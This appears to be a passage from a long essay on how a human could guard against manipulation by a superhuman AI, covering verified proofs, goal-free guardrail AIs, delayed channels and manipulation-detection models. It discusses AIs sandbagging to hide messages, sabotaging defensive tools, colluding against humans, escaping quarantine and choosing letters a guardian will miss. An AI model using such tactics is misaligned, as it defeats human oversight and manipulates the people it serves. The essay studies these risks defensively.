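The kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what a reader thinks it means. For example, Lean's ordinary subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 5 equals 0, and a reader who expects −3 could misunderstand a valid theorem. According to a passage quoted in a chat archive of the Lean community (2026), an expert still has to decide whether a formally verified proof addresses the intended mathematical meaning.

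The Navier–Stokes result could be misread in this way. OpenAI says that its proof establishes "statement C" of the official problem, and The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* says that the published claim is narrower than the one OpenAI had announced. Statement C allows a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. Someone who knew only the headline might wrongly take the claim to be that a fluid can break down without any outside force.

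The written explanation that accompanies a proof can be wrong even when the proof is valid. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this with a small example. The expression *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They wrote a faulty argument for this fact that factorises the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 at *x* = 0, where the true value is 1. They then asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean. It returned a valid proof based on the correct factorisation, so Lean's approval of that proof did not support the written argument.

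Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes work. One estimate in the paper requires four extra derivatives of a certain function, while the closest theorem in the Lean code requires five and is therefore weaker. Another estimate has a different bound in the code and is proved by a different argument. They say the Lean code does not verify the paper, but they don't claim the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the code does reflect a real solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

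They also argue that faithfully translating mathematical prose into Lean is, in general, harder than the *halting problem*, the task of deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, which no computer can solve in every case. This result is about all possible texts, so it doesn't prevent an expert from comparing one paper with one Lean file, though that may take months.

The readable paper is an unchecked message from the source, even when it comes with a valid proof. A strict channel would pass the Lean file, require people to read the formal statement very carefully, and discard the prose or label it as untested. At a meeting in London on 29 October, Kevin Buzzard, a Lean expert at Imperial College London, complained that the AI companies were doing only one part of the job. A hostile source could do the most harm in the part they leave to others.

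### True statements chosen to mislead

Suppose the doctor's hospital has to choose between two encryption schemes, A and B, for its patient records. The source sends a Lean proof that scheme A resists a large class of attacks. The hospital's experts confirm that the proof is valid and that the statement means what it appears to mean. The source also knows a quick way to break A by a method outside that class, and that B has no such weakness, but it mentions neither fact. The hospital picks A, and the source can now read every patient's file, even though it told no lies and the checker worked correctly.

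Improving the checker would not help here, because the source deceives by leaving things out. OpenAI's release shows how easily such omissions can arise without bad intent. The company published 372 successes from about 4,000 attempts but released no data on which problems its model had failed to solve. Readers can verify many of the successes, but they can't tell from them how often the model fails or on which problems.

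A proof also doesn't show how it was produced. Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* covers a dispute over academic conduct involving ten results that OpenAI released in August, all with Lean proofs. OpenAI said that single agents, each given one prompt, produced nearly all of the October papers. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that the mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises treating such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results.

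Even a channel that passes only theorems can carry a hidden message through which problems are solved. The choice of 372 problems out of 4,000 could encode about 1,780 bits, or some 220 characters of plain text, for a reader who knew the code. A source that could solve all 4,000 could send such a message by pretending to fail at the other 3,628. Nothing suggests that OpenAI's model did this.

Humans can reduce the problem by choosing the questions themselves, fixing the list in advance and publishing every failure beside the successes. The hospital could have asked for the fastest attack on A and the fastest attack on B. It would then at least have noticed if the source had answered only one. This works less well for dangers nobody has imagined, since nobody will ask about them. A true theorem can also be harmful in itself. If the source proved that a widely used code is easy to break, the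 channel would let through the proof and the method for breaking the code.

### An intermediary without goals

Selection is dangerous when the selector has goals, so *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes an AI that has none, called *Scientist AI*. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to develop it.

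The system has a *world model*, which produces theories that might explain the data, and an *inference machine*, which uses those theories to answer questions. Both represent uncertainty explicitly, so the answers are probabilities. The doctor could ask how likely it is that the new drug will cut attacks by at least a quarter among patients over sixty, given the trial results so far. The system might answer 70 percent with a short explanation, and she or another AI could then ask why each step holds. It would not email her patients, order the drug or follow up the next day on her decision.

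Such a system could be the source itself, or it could stand between the doctor and a more dangerous source. Bengio and colleagues want to use it in the second way, as a *guardrail* that estimates the probability that another AI's proposed action will cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high. Delivering a letter is also an action, so the guardrail could estimate how likely the letter is to change the doctor's mind in a way she would reject if she understood it, and block the letter if that probability exceeds a limit she had set.

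The argument that Scientist AI would have no motive to persuade starts with training. Companies train today's AI agents partly by rewarding them for reaching goals or pleasing people, and an agent may learn that persuasion helps with both. Scientist AI would learn to explain what people say without imitating it. A simple scoring rule shows why rewarding accurate prediction gives a system little reason to persuade. Suppose an event happens 70 percent of the time, and the penalty is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A system that states 0.7 gets an average penalty of 0.21. If it states 0.9 to make the doctor more confident, it gets 0.25. Any exaggeration raises its average penalty, and the rule doesn't reward it for her confidence.

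This reasoning fails if a prediction can change the event it describes. If the system announces that the suffrage motion is 95 percent certain to pass, its opponents may stay at home and make the forecast come true. A system trained on such results could learn to steer the world towards whatever is easy to predict. Bengio and colleagues would therefore keep the training objective separate from real-world interactions. They would also ask the system to predict what would happen in an imagined world where it does not exist or has no effect. A second copy of the system could then withhold any forecast likely to influence an election or break some other ethical guideline.

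They also claim that more computing power would make the system safer, because its training has a single best solution, the correct probabilities, and more computation should bring it closer to that solution. They cite evidence that present-day AI systems, by contrast, become more prone to deception as companies train them with more computation.

Of the several objections to all this, the one about users troubles me most. Bengio and colleagues point out that probabilities are enough to design good experiments, because one can ask which experiment is likely to be most informative. But a user could also ask which of a thousand letters is most likely to make the doctor vote yes, and then send that one. The system would still have no goals, but its user would have a very effective tool for persuasion. Goal-free AI removes one possible manipulator, but whoever controls the questions could still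 manipulate the doctor.

Another objection is that the guarantee applies to the best solution, which a real network with limited data and computation only approximates. The errors might be harmless noise, or they might include something that behaves like a goal. Bengio and colleagues devote part of their research plan to preventing agency from emerging by accident. But the plan is argued without equations, and it can't show how large the remaining errors would be in a superhuman system.

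The explanations raise the selection problem again in a milder form. A surprising result may have ten true explanations, and a short summary has room for two. Even a system with no agenda to serve has to choose which two to include, and its designers' idea of a good explanation will affect every reader. Moral questions are harder still, because no observation can test the answer, and it is unclear what it would mean to assign a probability to the claim that digital minds ought to have the vote.

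Finally, companies have strong reasons to build agents, because agents can both describe work and do it. If companies build them, the doctor will face a source with goals, and Scientist AI can help her only as an intermediary. It would have to predict the effect of messages from a system that may be more capable than it is, which is the same difficulty a guardian faces.

### What delay buys, and what it can't stop

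Suppose the doctor chooses a slowed channel, accepting one letter a month and agreeing not to act on it until the next arrives. She can use the month to show the letter to colleagues, including some who dislike her politics. If it predicts that attacks will decline among her older patients first, she can wait to see whether they do before she believes the rest. Some of the enthusiasm the letter aroused may also fade in the meantime.

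The mathematical releases of 2026 give some idea of how long such a delay should be. Mathematicians found the sign error within a day of the October release, but the mismatch between the Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code took four weeks to become public. Anyone who had waited a month before relying on either release would have avoided both errors. OpenAI also claims to have partly solved the Yang–Mills problem, but its delay there is less useful, because it is keeping its model's 1,147-page proof private until a committee of five physicists is satisfied that it is correct. Mathematicians complain that the secrecy makes needless errors more likely, because five people are looking for mistakes instead of thousands. The doctor will usually learn more if many people can read a message early and everybody waits before acting on it.

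Delay also makes slow drift easier to see. The doctor's medical association could randomly choose half of its members to receive the source's letters a year later than the rest. Suppose that after a year the early readers rate their support for digital suffrage at 55 out of 100 and the others at 42 (again, the numbers are invented). The letters have then probably moved opinion by 13 points, which no single reader would have noticed in herself. The comparison doesn't show whether good arguments or manipulation caused the shift, but it gives the association a reason to find out. It only works for the first year, because the second group then starts reading the letters too.

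A slow channel also gives the source less feedback. In a live chat, it can see that an argument has failed and try another within seconds, whereas with monthly letters it can adjust only twelve times a year. But the limit doesn't slow the source's thinking. A source that thinks a thousand times faster than a human has the equivalent of more than eighty years to compose each letter, and it can spend that time modelling the one person who will read it.

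*Anti-Superpersuasion Interventions*, a 2025 forum proposal, would limit the rate, medium and type of an AI's output, on the assumption that persuasion has to work gradually. If a single letter could permanently win the doctor over, a monthly limit would at most delay it. The persuasive effects measured so far are modest and fade, which supports the assumption, but no experiment has involved a superhuman author. A patient source is also a problem, because it might move her by one point a letter for twenty years.

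If the source's letter warns of a contaminated vaccine, a month's delay may kill people. Any workable rule therefore needs an exception for emergencies, and a manipulative source will soon learn what counts as one. Competition also makes waiting harder. If a hospital waits a month before using each new treatment, a rival that doesn't wait will cure people sooner, and the first hospital's patients may object to the delay. A government can enforce one slow channel for a whole country, as Tokugawa Japan did for a long time with European traders, but a doctor acting alone can limit only her own contact with the source.

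### Postponing moral questions

People could also use delay selectively, accepting technical help during the years of fastest change but putting off their hardest moral arguments until life had settled down. In the meantime, they would tell their AI systems not to count messages from untrusted sources as evidence about what is good. If they wanted to make moral progress during this period, they would rely on material they had carefully chosen for the purpose.

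For the doctor, this would mean testing the drug now and leaving digital suffrage for later. Her guardian could still read her the source's argument if she insisted, but it would not update its picture of her values just because the argument impressed her. To think the question through, she might use books from before the source existed, conversations with people who have had little contact with it, and her own notes from earlier years. All of these have biases, but the source did not choose or write any of them with her in mind.

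The plan is appealing because checking works worst on moral questions. If the doctor can't tell good moral arguments from merely skilful ones during a confusing period, it seems reasonable to wait until she has better tools, provided she survives the period with her values more or less intact.

It could fail because people may not stop arguing. Many enjoy arguing, and some would instruct their AI systems to let every debate through, including manipulation. It could also fail because communities may not be able to trust one another again afterwards. If half of the doctor's colleagues have spent ten years talking freely with the source, she may be unable to tell which of their new opinions are their own, and they may have the same doubt about anyone who spent those years reading only what she selected.

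Some moral questions also need answers soon. The drug will be scarce at first, and somebody has to decide which patients get it. If digital minds deserve the vote, each year of delay wrongs them, possibly in enormous numbers, and they could fairly object that the humans who want more time to think also benefit from the delay. Postponing a final answer therefore requires a provisional policy, and the people who write it will have to rely on their current moral judgement.

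## The case against relying on an intermediary

Critics of guardians and narrow channels fall into two camps. Some think a source dangerous enough to fear would outwit any safeguard people put in its way, or would turn out to have built the safeguard itself. Others think words can't do enough harm for anyone to need protection from them, or that the protection wrongs the people it covers. The two camps disagree about how much a clever message can do, but both would tell the doctor not to rely on an intermediary.

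### A guardian that arrives too late

Kokotajlo (2025) replies to Buterin's essay almost passage by passage in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, posted on the forum LessWrong. He agrees with much of it. He too would rather not see a single AI dominate the world, and he accepts that slower progress would leave more time to build defences. He also expects events to move somewhat more slowly than in his own scenario. But he doubts that readers would have the loyal analyser Buterin wants for them.

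In the branch of *AI 2027* that ends in extinction, nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. The leading American company wrongly believes it has solved the problem. Its Chinese rival has raced just as hard, so the rival's AI is disloyal too, and American leaders would not trust a Chinese analyser anyway. Academics or a small company might work out in 2028 how to build a trustworthy AI of about human ability, but by then the leading AI would be far ahead and could hold them back further with distractions and unhelpful regulation. Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write his own version of the story and predicted that Buterin would get stuck explaining who built the analysers and when.

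Part of the dispute is about how much a short lead matters. Kokotajlo fears that a loyal AI six months behind a disloyal one would lose to it. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the front, but he expects the extra work of making an AI trustworthy to set a company back by more than three months. The researcher Tom Davidson replied that a takeover and the physical defences against it would both take years, because somebody has to build the factories and machines. If so, a six-month lag seems tolerable. Davidson also saw this as a reason not to merge all AI projects into one, since a single trustworthy AI among several would be very valuable.

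Davidson's reply is more convincing for air filters than for guardians. A factory takes years to build, but an AI could talk to a president or a doctor on its first day. Anyone who waits six months for a guardian will read the source's letters without one during that time.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for more than two decades, made a more general complaint without having read Buterin's essay. Some people had lost touch with reality during long conversations with chatbots. He asked why, if defensive AI always keeps pace with harmful AI, nobody had already built an AI to talk such people out of their delusions. He added that governments had not shut down risky virus research even after the Covid-19 pandemic. His argument applies even without a hostile superintelligence, as long as society is slow to protect itself. Taiwan's message checkers are a partial counterexample, though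 they deal with a kind of fraud that was already costing people money.

### Who builds the guardian

Even if the doctor gets a guardian in time, someone has to design it, and in a world with superhuman AI the best designer will probably be an AI. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, raised this objection in the same discussion. Buterin relies on defensive technology, but in *AI 2027* all of it would come from AIs, and the best of them belong to one coalition. If a defence stood in their way, they could fail to invent it or deliver a poor version. The doctor's guardian might pass all its tests and catch every scam and threat, yet miss the danger in one kind of letter.

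More companies would not necessarily help. Demski expects that even hundreds of them would train their AIs by similar methods on similar data, and he notes that an AI trained on another's output can start to behave like it. A trick that fools one person's guardian would fail on a neighbour's, as Buterin hopes, only if the two guardians have different weaknesses.

Davidson thought an AI would find it hard to hold back a defence without being detected. He imagined a company whose staff ask their AI for the fifty most promising defensive projects and separately ask human experts for fifty. If the experts come up with an excellent idea that the AI missed, the staff have some evidence that the AI is holding back, and they can train it to stop. He doubted a real company would go to so much trouble, and wasn't sure how much doing so would help.

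Kokotajlo answered with an analogy to OpenAI. He argued that outside experts could easily list ten things the company should do to limit its own power, and he guesses that it is doing none of them. Yet people don't agree that this proves bad intent, because there are always innocent reasons for having other priorities. A disloyal AI could likewise run many impressive defensive projects and neglect the few that would stop it.

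Another researcher, Lukas Finnveden, agreed with Davidson. He wrote that a few non-profits could not change OpenAI's behaviour, but the government and an overwhelming majority of civil society together could, and that a company's whole staff has similar power over its AI. Kokotajlo accepted this. He had been imagining a company whose leaders trust the AI while a few junior employees worry. Davidson's test therefore needs leaders who are already suspicious, and it can expose only omissions that a human expert can notice.

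### Informers, deals and poisoned tools

Finnveden was closer to the pessimists on whether AIs would side with one another. He thought that if there were several disloyal superintelligences and no loyal one, they would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide what they won.

Davidson asked why AIs would side with each other when any one of them could side with the humans. A single defector could inform on all the rest. Humans could openly offer it a reward and back the offer with courts and contracts, whereas AIs that plan to break the law can hardly rely on each other's promises. He compared them to revolutionaries who turn on one another once they have destroyed the rule of law. If the AI's wants are easy to satisfy, the reward might not need to be large.

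Finnveden likes the idea of offering deals but doesn't think it would reliably work. The AIs could arrange for each to keep some bargaining power after a takeover, so they would not need to trust promises. He also thinks it less than 50 percent likely that humans would offer a large share of future resources, even if doing so would save them. Once the AIs were capable enough, people probably couldn't tell which of two AIs accusing each other was telling the truth. Davidson replies that some evidence is plain to anyone, such as an AI caught trying to copy itself out of the laboratory.

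For the doctor, an informer would be a rival AI that annotates the source's letter. She would benefit from the disagreement between the two, as a jury benefits from hearing two lawyers, as long as she could follow it.

Thane Ruthenis, another participant, rejected such deals altogether. He argued that humans with unenhanced minds can't check or enforce an agreement with a superintelligence, so it will betray them once they are no longer useful. If they ask it for tools to check it with, it will supply tools that don't really work. He thinks even demanding mathematical proof wouldn't help, because the AI would exploit bugs in their proof checkers, or predictable errors in how humans understand what the tools do.

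This objection also applies to checkable channels. It can be partly answered, because humans wrote Lean's kernel and can require every proof to pass a second, independent checker. Ruthenis gives no evidence that every such program has a flaw a superhuman mind could exploit. His point about human misunderstanding is harder to answer, because no proof checker prevents it.

Most of these arguments assume that no loyal mind of comparable power exists. If the doctor had one, it could build her guardian and inspect any tool the source offered. Kokotajlo acknowledges this when he discusses Buterin's imagined wearable device that would protect its owner from any infection. He would expect such a device to exist if a trustworthy superintelligence were competing with the others. Demski's point about similar training explains how even a crowded market might contain no loyal mind. Yudkowsky's complaint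 doesn't depend on the assumption, because even if a loyal mind existed, people might not bother to turn it into a guardian.

The discussion also concerns AIs that want to seize power. In the society that Bostrom and Shulman describe, the source might instead be a digital mind that wants the vote but has no plan to overthrow anyone. Other AIs would then have less reason to protect its secrets, which would weaken the pessimists' case.

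### A message nobody can clean

Astronomers have considered a version of this problem in which the source is extraterrestrial. Hippke and Learned (2018) argue in *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible* that nobody can decontaminate a complex message with certainty. Earlier writers had proposed decontaminating any signal before studying it in detail.

People can study some messages on paper, such as plain text or a picture made of black and white dots. Ink on paper can't infect a computer, so any harm has to come from the meaning. An announcement that the senders will blow up the Sun tomorrow could cause panic whether or not it was true. Long technical messages are riskier because people need computers to read them. If the senders compressed the data, somebody has to run billions of their instructions to unpack it. Even TeX, the typesetting system that mathematicians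 use for formulas, is a complete programming language, so a page of equations written in it could contain a virus.

The obvious precaution is quarantine. Hippke and Learned imagine that the message contains an AI which offers to answer questions. A careful government runs it on an isolated computer on the Moon, with fusion bombs ready to destroy it. The researchers have to talk to it, or there would be no point in running it. It offers them a cure for cancer and asks for 10 percent more computing power in return. This looks like a good bargain, but once they start trading there is no clear place to stop. One night it tells a guard that it can save his dying daughter. Someone leaks the secret, and a public movement forms to set the AI free. Hippke and Learned conclude that if the AI has some chance of escaping in every period, it will eventually get out.

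That last step assumes that the yearly risk of escape doesn't fall quickly. If the risk stayed at 1 percent a year, the AI would have about a 63 percent chance of escaping within a century. But if its keepers learned from experience and halved the risk every year, the total chance would stay below 2 percent forever. The result depends on whether the keepers improve faster than the AI, and it would be rash to count on that with a superhuman AI.

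Hippke and Learned say that a risk-averse reader would have to destroy the message, but they still "strongly encourage" reading it because they believe that the risk is very small and the potential benefit very large. They don't calculate either quantity. Part of their reasoning is that friendly senders may be much more common than malicious ones.

The argument applies only partly to the doctor's situation. It shows that no filter is certain to work, but a filter could still remove most of the danger. It also treats plain text as technically safe, while the doctor is particularly worried about plain text because undue influence works through meaning. And the source can see how she reacts and write again, which the sender of a single old signal from a distant star could not do.

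### Perhaps people are hard to persuade

Yudkowsky (2016) challenged the economist Bryan Caplan to say which of several claims about dangerous AI he denied. One was that an AI with almost any goal would want to convince its programmers that it was friendly, and would hide its real thoughts until it was nearly certain of victory. Caplan (2016) agreed with that claim, but disagreed that AI was likely to become vastly more capable in a short time, and said he would be grateful to have self-driving cars within ten years. He expected governments to build some nasty AIs on purpose, but did not find this any scarier than existing nasty governments.

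So Caplan accepts that a superhuman mind would have a motive to deceive the doctor, but doubts that it would be able to. He thinks she would face something like a government or a clever salesman, and people deal with both without a guardian. Rulers have always had advisers who knew more than they did, and have often protected themselves by listening to advisers who disliked each other. The comparison seems fair as long as the doctor can follow what her advisers say.

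Other sceptics doubt that extraordinary persuasion exists even among humans. Famous politicians typically rose to power only once or twice, which suggests that their success depended more on suiting their time and place than on an ability to win over anybody. Hypnosis works mainly on people who want it to work. Persuading others has long helped humans survive and have children, so evolution may already have brought the skill close to its limit, unlike skill at mathematics, which gave no such advantage.

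Someone who believes in strong persuasion can accept most of this. A preacher might persuade one person but not her neighbour, who is persuaded by a salesman instead. An AI that could use the right approach for each of them would persuade more people than any human has, even if it never did better with any individual than the best human persuader could.

The psychologist Hugo Mercier makes the best-known scientific case that people are hard to persuade in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). McKenna's draft paper *Sophistry on Steroids* draws on it to argue that people are "epistemically vigilant", meaning that they have evolved to look for signs that a speaker is untrustworthy or doesn't have their interests at heart. This would explain why propaganda and advertising typically change attitudes only slightly, if at all. McKenna infers that there may be limits on how persuadable humans are that no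 technology would remove.

If this is right, a filter might guard against the less likely mistake. A suspicious doctor is more likely to reject a sound theory about her patients' disease than to fall for a bad argument about voting, and a guardian that adds warnings will make her even more suspicious.

AI has now changed opinions more than champion debaters could, which doesn't fit the sceptical view very well, although most of the change faded within months. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, calls those results definitive. McKenna relied on studies from 2023 and 2024, in which AI was roughly as persuasive as people. Vigilance also depends on noticing signs of bad faith or incompetence, and a source that has given excellent medical advice for a year shows very few of them.

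### Too many arguments from too few suppliers

McKenna argues that if AI never becomes much more persuasive than a human and offers only genuine reasons, it is not irrational to change one's mind in response, since people do the same when a well-informed friend gives them a good argument. McKenna still sees a danger in how many arguments AI could supply and in who controls that supply.

On most disputed questions there are good arguments for several incompatible answers. No one can think of them all, so people rely on others to supply them, through conversation, newspapers and universities. Writing and spreading an argument takes a person time and effort, but an AI company can produce huge numbers of them in minutes. Very few companies can build the most capable systems, so those few could determine which side of a question seems to have the stronger case, even if they meant well.

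This gives the doctor a reason to want help that has little to do with irresistible messages. A guardian that judges letters one at a time would not be enough, because a thousand arguments for digital suffrage may each be sound. Something like Forethought's deep briefing would suit her better. But if she got it from one of the same few companies, that company would control both the supply of arguments and which ones she saw.

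McKenna doubts that rules could settle the matter. If health officials use persuasive AI to promote a new vaccine, whether this counts as honest persuasion depends on whether the vaccine is worth having, which is what its supporters and opponents disagree about. A rule that allowed AI to persuade people only of true things would give them something new to fight over, and so would any rule about which messages guardians should block.

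### Filtering people for their own good

The philosopher Alvin Goldman named the moral issue in *Epistemic Paternalism* (1991). In a leading example, a judge may keep a defendant's earlier crimes from the jury because jurors are liable to give them too much weight. She substitutes her judgement for theirs to help them reach the truth. Goldman considers the objection that people should reason from all the relevant evidence. He answers that this may be good advice for someone weighing evidence without being a good rule for someone who decides what others will see.

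In a 2013 book, Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij defended epistemic paternalism, which he defines as interfering with how people inquire, without consulting them, in order to improve what they believe. He argues that people can't be relied on to adopt protections by themselves, because they make predictable errors and overestimate their own judgement. He considers the interference justified only if there is good evidence that everyone affected will be better off as a thinker and the reasons for it don't conflict with other reasons, such as moral ones.

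A guardian that the doctor chose for herself mostly escapes the charge, because she was consulted. But the charge returns when she changes her mind. She might tell the guardian in January to hold back political letters, then ask in June to see one. If the guardian refuses, it enforces her earlier wishes against her present ones. If it gives in at once, it protects her only when she isn't tempted. A sensible compromise would be for the guardian to list everything it has withheld and release any item a few days after she asks. Without such a list she can't know what she is missing, so her original consent will be a weaker justification every year.

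A filter that the state imposes on everybody is much harder to defend, even using Goldman's argument. A jury sits for one trial, under public rules, and lawyers for both sides can argue about what to exclude, whereas a national filter might last for decades and affect how people vote. Nobody has the evidence that Ahlstrom-Vij requires, because nobody has tested such a filter against a superhuman source. And if the source is a digital mind asking for political rights, the humans who run the filter have an interest in silencing it, and it could reasonably complain that they are doing so as well as sheltering the doctor.

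A compulsory filter is easier to defend as a kind of quarantine, which protects other people, than as protection for the reader herself. If the source wins over enough voters, people who never read its letters will also have to live under the resulting laws. This argument avoids the charge of paternalism, but governments have long used the same reasoning to justify censorship.

The superhuman mind can be paternalistic too. McKenna mentions philosophers who worry that even rational argument can be coercive when one party has much more power, because listeners can't tell whether the argument or the speaker's power persuaded them. If a superhuman mind argued the doctor into a healthier diet, a new career and a different vote, all for her own benefit, it might leave her less free than a guardian that only hid some of the mind's letters from her.

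### Strengthening the reader instead

If the trouble is that the doctor is slower and weaker than the source, one alternative is to enhance her. She could start with better training and perhaps drugs that improve memory, and later she might get a brain implant or move her mind into a computer, which people can do by 2029 in the *AI 2027* scenario. Once she could think as fast as the source, she could read and judge the letters herself. Even Ruthenis limits his pessimism about bargaining with a superintelligence to "unaugmented humanity".

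Humans may need many decades to invent a safe implant that greatly improves reasoning, but the source could probably design one next week. If the doctor accepted it, she would be judging the source with reasoning that the source had altered. Ruthenis's warning about poisoned tools applies most strongly here. Kokotajlo similarly argues that if the only superintelligences were disloyal, they would be the ones developing the protective wearable, and they would sabotage it wherever that served their plans. A bad implant could change the doctor's judgement so that she approves of the result, whereas she can still find the mistake in a bad letter later because the letter leaves her judgement intact.

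Some precautions would help. She could accept only changes that human scientists understand, though this would rule out the largest ones for a long time. A few volunteers could go first while their colleagues stayed as they were, and all of them could write down their views on digital suffrage before the operation and a year after it. If the enhanced group moved sharply towards the source's position, that would be a warning but not proof, because cleverer people might have seen that the source was right, and their unenhanced colleagues would find it hard to tell whether they had.

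Enhancement would also reach some people before others. If the doctor's hospital could afford only one implant, the rest of the staff would ask the colleague who had it to explain the source's letters, and she would become their intermediary.

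## Whether a weaker intermediary can recognise a stronger mind's manipulation

The colleague with the implant would be cleverer than the doctor but probably still no match for the source, and the same would be true of most guardians the doctor could get. How much such a guardian can help her depends on how hard it is to recognise manipulation compared with producing it. If recognising a manipulative letter were much easier than writing one, as checking a number's factors is much easier than finding them, a modestly capable guardian would be enough. Even a guardian as clever as the source would fail if recognising the manipulation were harder than writing the letter.

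### As hard to spot as to write

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, took a position between these two in a 2021 exchange with Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about philosophy and AI. Dai asked how people could avoid hostile messages without retreating into a bubble of trusted contacts. Christiano thought that recognising a harmful message takes about as much skill as crafting it.

Suppose the source drafts a hundred letters, predicts how the doctor would react to each, and sends the one most likely to win her over. A guardian that predicts her reactions equally well will predict the same effect that made the source choose that letter, without having to write it or read the other ninety-nine. This is why parity in predicting her reactions matters, and a Scientist AI acting as a guardrail would need it too.

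Christiano claimed only that a defender as capable as the attacker can keep up. He said that the defender has to cover every approach while the attacker picks one, but that the defender also controls what reaches the reader, and that deposits and legal penalties can make failed attempts expensive. He compared the problem to computer security, and thought that it didn't seem especially hard in principle but that civilisation might not cope with it in practice.

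### Why the source can't steer a guardian that knows as much

He backed the claim with a small model. Let X be the judgement the doctor would reach about digital suffrage after ideal deliberation. X′ is the judgement she actually reaches, and X″ is her guardian's best estimate of X after seeing X′. The source sends a message, M, that distorts X′, hoping the guardian will mistake the distorted view for her considered one and act on it.

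Christiano said that, if the guardian knows everything the attacker knows, M can't push X″ in any direction the attacker could predict. He left out the derivation, which is short. Let K be what the guardian knows before the letter arrives, and E[X | K] its expected value of X given K.

1. The source has no information that the guardian lacks, so its choice of letter reveals nothing new about X. Therefore E[X | K, M] = E[X | K].
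2. The guardian doesn't yet know how the doctor will react. Averaged over all her possible reactions, its later estimate must equal its present one, so E[X″ | K, M] = E[X | K, M]. If it expected its estimate to rise, it would already have a reason to raise it.
3. Together these give E[X″ | K, M] = E[X | K] for every letter the source could send. Since the source knows no more than K, it can't foresee a shift in X″ either.

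Suppose the guardian thinks the doctor's ideal rating of digital suffrage is equally likely to be 30 or 60 out of 100, so its estimate is 45. The letter adds 20 points to the rating she would otherwise have given. She now says 50 or 80, and the guardian subtracts 20 to get 30 or 60, so its estimate still averages 45. If the letter instead brings her to 80 regardless of the merits, the guardian learns nothing from her answer and its estimate stays at 45. Christiano also made the point that when a message predictably changes her judgement, the guardian knows to treat that judgement as weaker evidence.

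Without parity, the protection partly fails. A guardian that believes the letter adds only 5 points will subtract too little, and its estimate will average 60. The model's main assumption also fails if the source knows facts that the guardian doesn't, because the source can then choose which of them to mention. The guardian would still expect no drift, given what it knows, but the source could predict it.

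The result is also limited because it protects the guardian's estimate but not the doctor's. She may still believe the figure is 80 and vote accordingly. To prevent that, the guardian has to predict the 20 points and warn her before she reads the letter.

Christiano listed further complications. Nobody has defined ideal deliberation. A guardian that defers to its user does more than treat her opinions as evidence, so it may have to follow an instruction that it thinks the source manipulated her into giving. Other people's opinions are also evidence about X, which helps an attacker who knows more about those people than the guardian does.

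### How many letters it takes to notice

Dai pressed Christiano on a slower attack, in which someone tells an AI to talk to Christiano in that person's name, for years if necessary, until Christiano adopts some ideology and spreads it to his friends. Each message is one that an ordinary friend might send. Dai asked for a single example of useful information a filter could provide about such a message. He guessed that the filter might flag anything the friend would be unlikely to say unprompted, but he worried that such filters would end up steering moral progress.

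Christiano preferred to look at how messages affect the reader rather than guess whether the sender is compromised. He imagined an attacker that samples a few things a person might naturally say and sends the one that moves the reader furthest towards the attacker's goal. The effect of one such message could be chance, but he thought that after a few, the defender would notice that the errors keep going in the same direction.

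Neither of them said how many "a few" is. The figures below are the author's calculations, based on very simple assumptions. Suppose that natural letters about digital suffrage move the doctor's opinion by normally distributed amounts, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one point on her 100-point scale. The source drafts several natural letters and sends the one that most favours its aim. If it drafts two, each letter it sends will move her an average of 0.56 points towards that aim, and if it drafts ten, 1.54 points.

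A guardian with parity can see each letter's effect and keep a running average. After *n* honest letters, chance alone gives that average a standard deviation of 1/√*n*, so a steady push of *m* points shifts it by *m*√*n* standard deviations. Suppose the guardian raises the alarm at three standard deviations, which an honest sender would reach by chance about once in 740 times. Setting *m*√*n* = 3 gives *n* = 9/*m*². The shift therefore reaches the alarm level, on average, after about 28 letters if the source picks the better of two drafts, and after about 4 if it picks the best of ten.

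In this model, the greedier source, which picks from ten drafts, moves the doctor less before the alarm is due. If the effects are additive, it has moved her by about 6 points by then, while the more patient source has moved her by about 16 when its own alarm is due. At one letter a month, the patient source also has more than two years before anyone suspects it.

A weaker guardian takes longer. If its estimates correlate only 0.5 with the true effects, the signal it sees is half as strong, and it needs four times as many letters, about 113 and 15. A correlation of 0.1 raises the numbers to roughly 2,800 and 380. The source gains little from writing more drafts, since even a hundred would raise its average push only to 2.51 points, which a guardian with parity would notice within a letter or two. A source that understands the doctor better than her guardian does is therefore a greater danger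 to her than one that writes more drafts.

The weaker guardian has a worse problem if the source can predict both the doctor's reactions and the guardian's estimates. The source can then choose letters whose effects the guardian will miss. If it picks each letter from ten drafts, and the guardian's estimates have a correlation of 0.5 with the actual effects, it could move her by 1.33 points a letter while those estimates averaged zero. Even with a correlation of 0.9, it could move her by 0.67 points a letter undetected. The guardian can make this harder by keeping its estimates secret, but the source learns a little about them whenever a letter gets through.

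### When nobody knows where honest argument leads

These calculations all assume that natural letters have an average effect of zero. Suppose the guardian doesn't know their average, and finds that a thousand letters have moved the doctor by an average of 0.56 points. The source may be picking the better of two drafts, or it may be sincere, with honest letters on this subject moving people by that much anyway. The evidence fits both explanations equally well, and another thousand letters would only make the 0.56 estimate more precise.

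A rough estimate of the natural average is of limited help. If the guardian's uncertainty about it has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, a source that picks from two drafts will never stand out by more than about 1.1 standard deviations, however many letters it sends. A source that picks from ten would stand out by three standard deviations after about 76 letters, compared with 4 if the guardian knew the average exactly. The guardian could also look at the spread, since hand-picked letters vary less in their effect than natural ones, but it would need to know the natural spread, and a careful source could imitate that spread.

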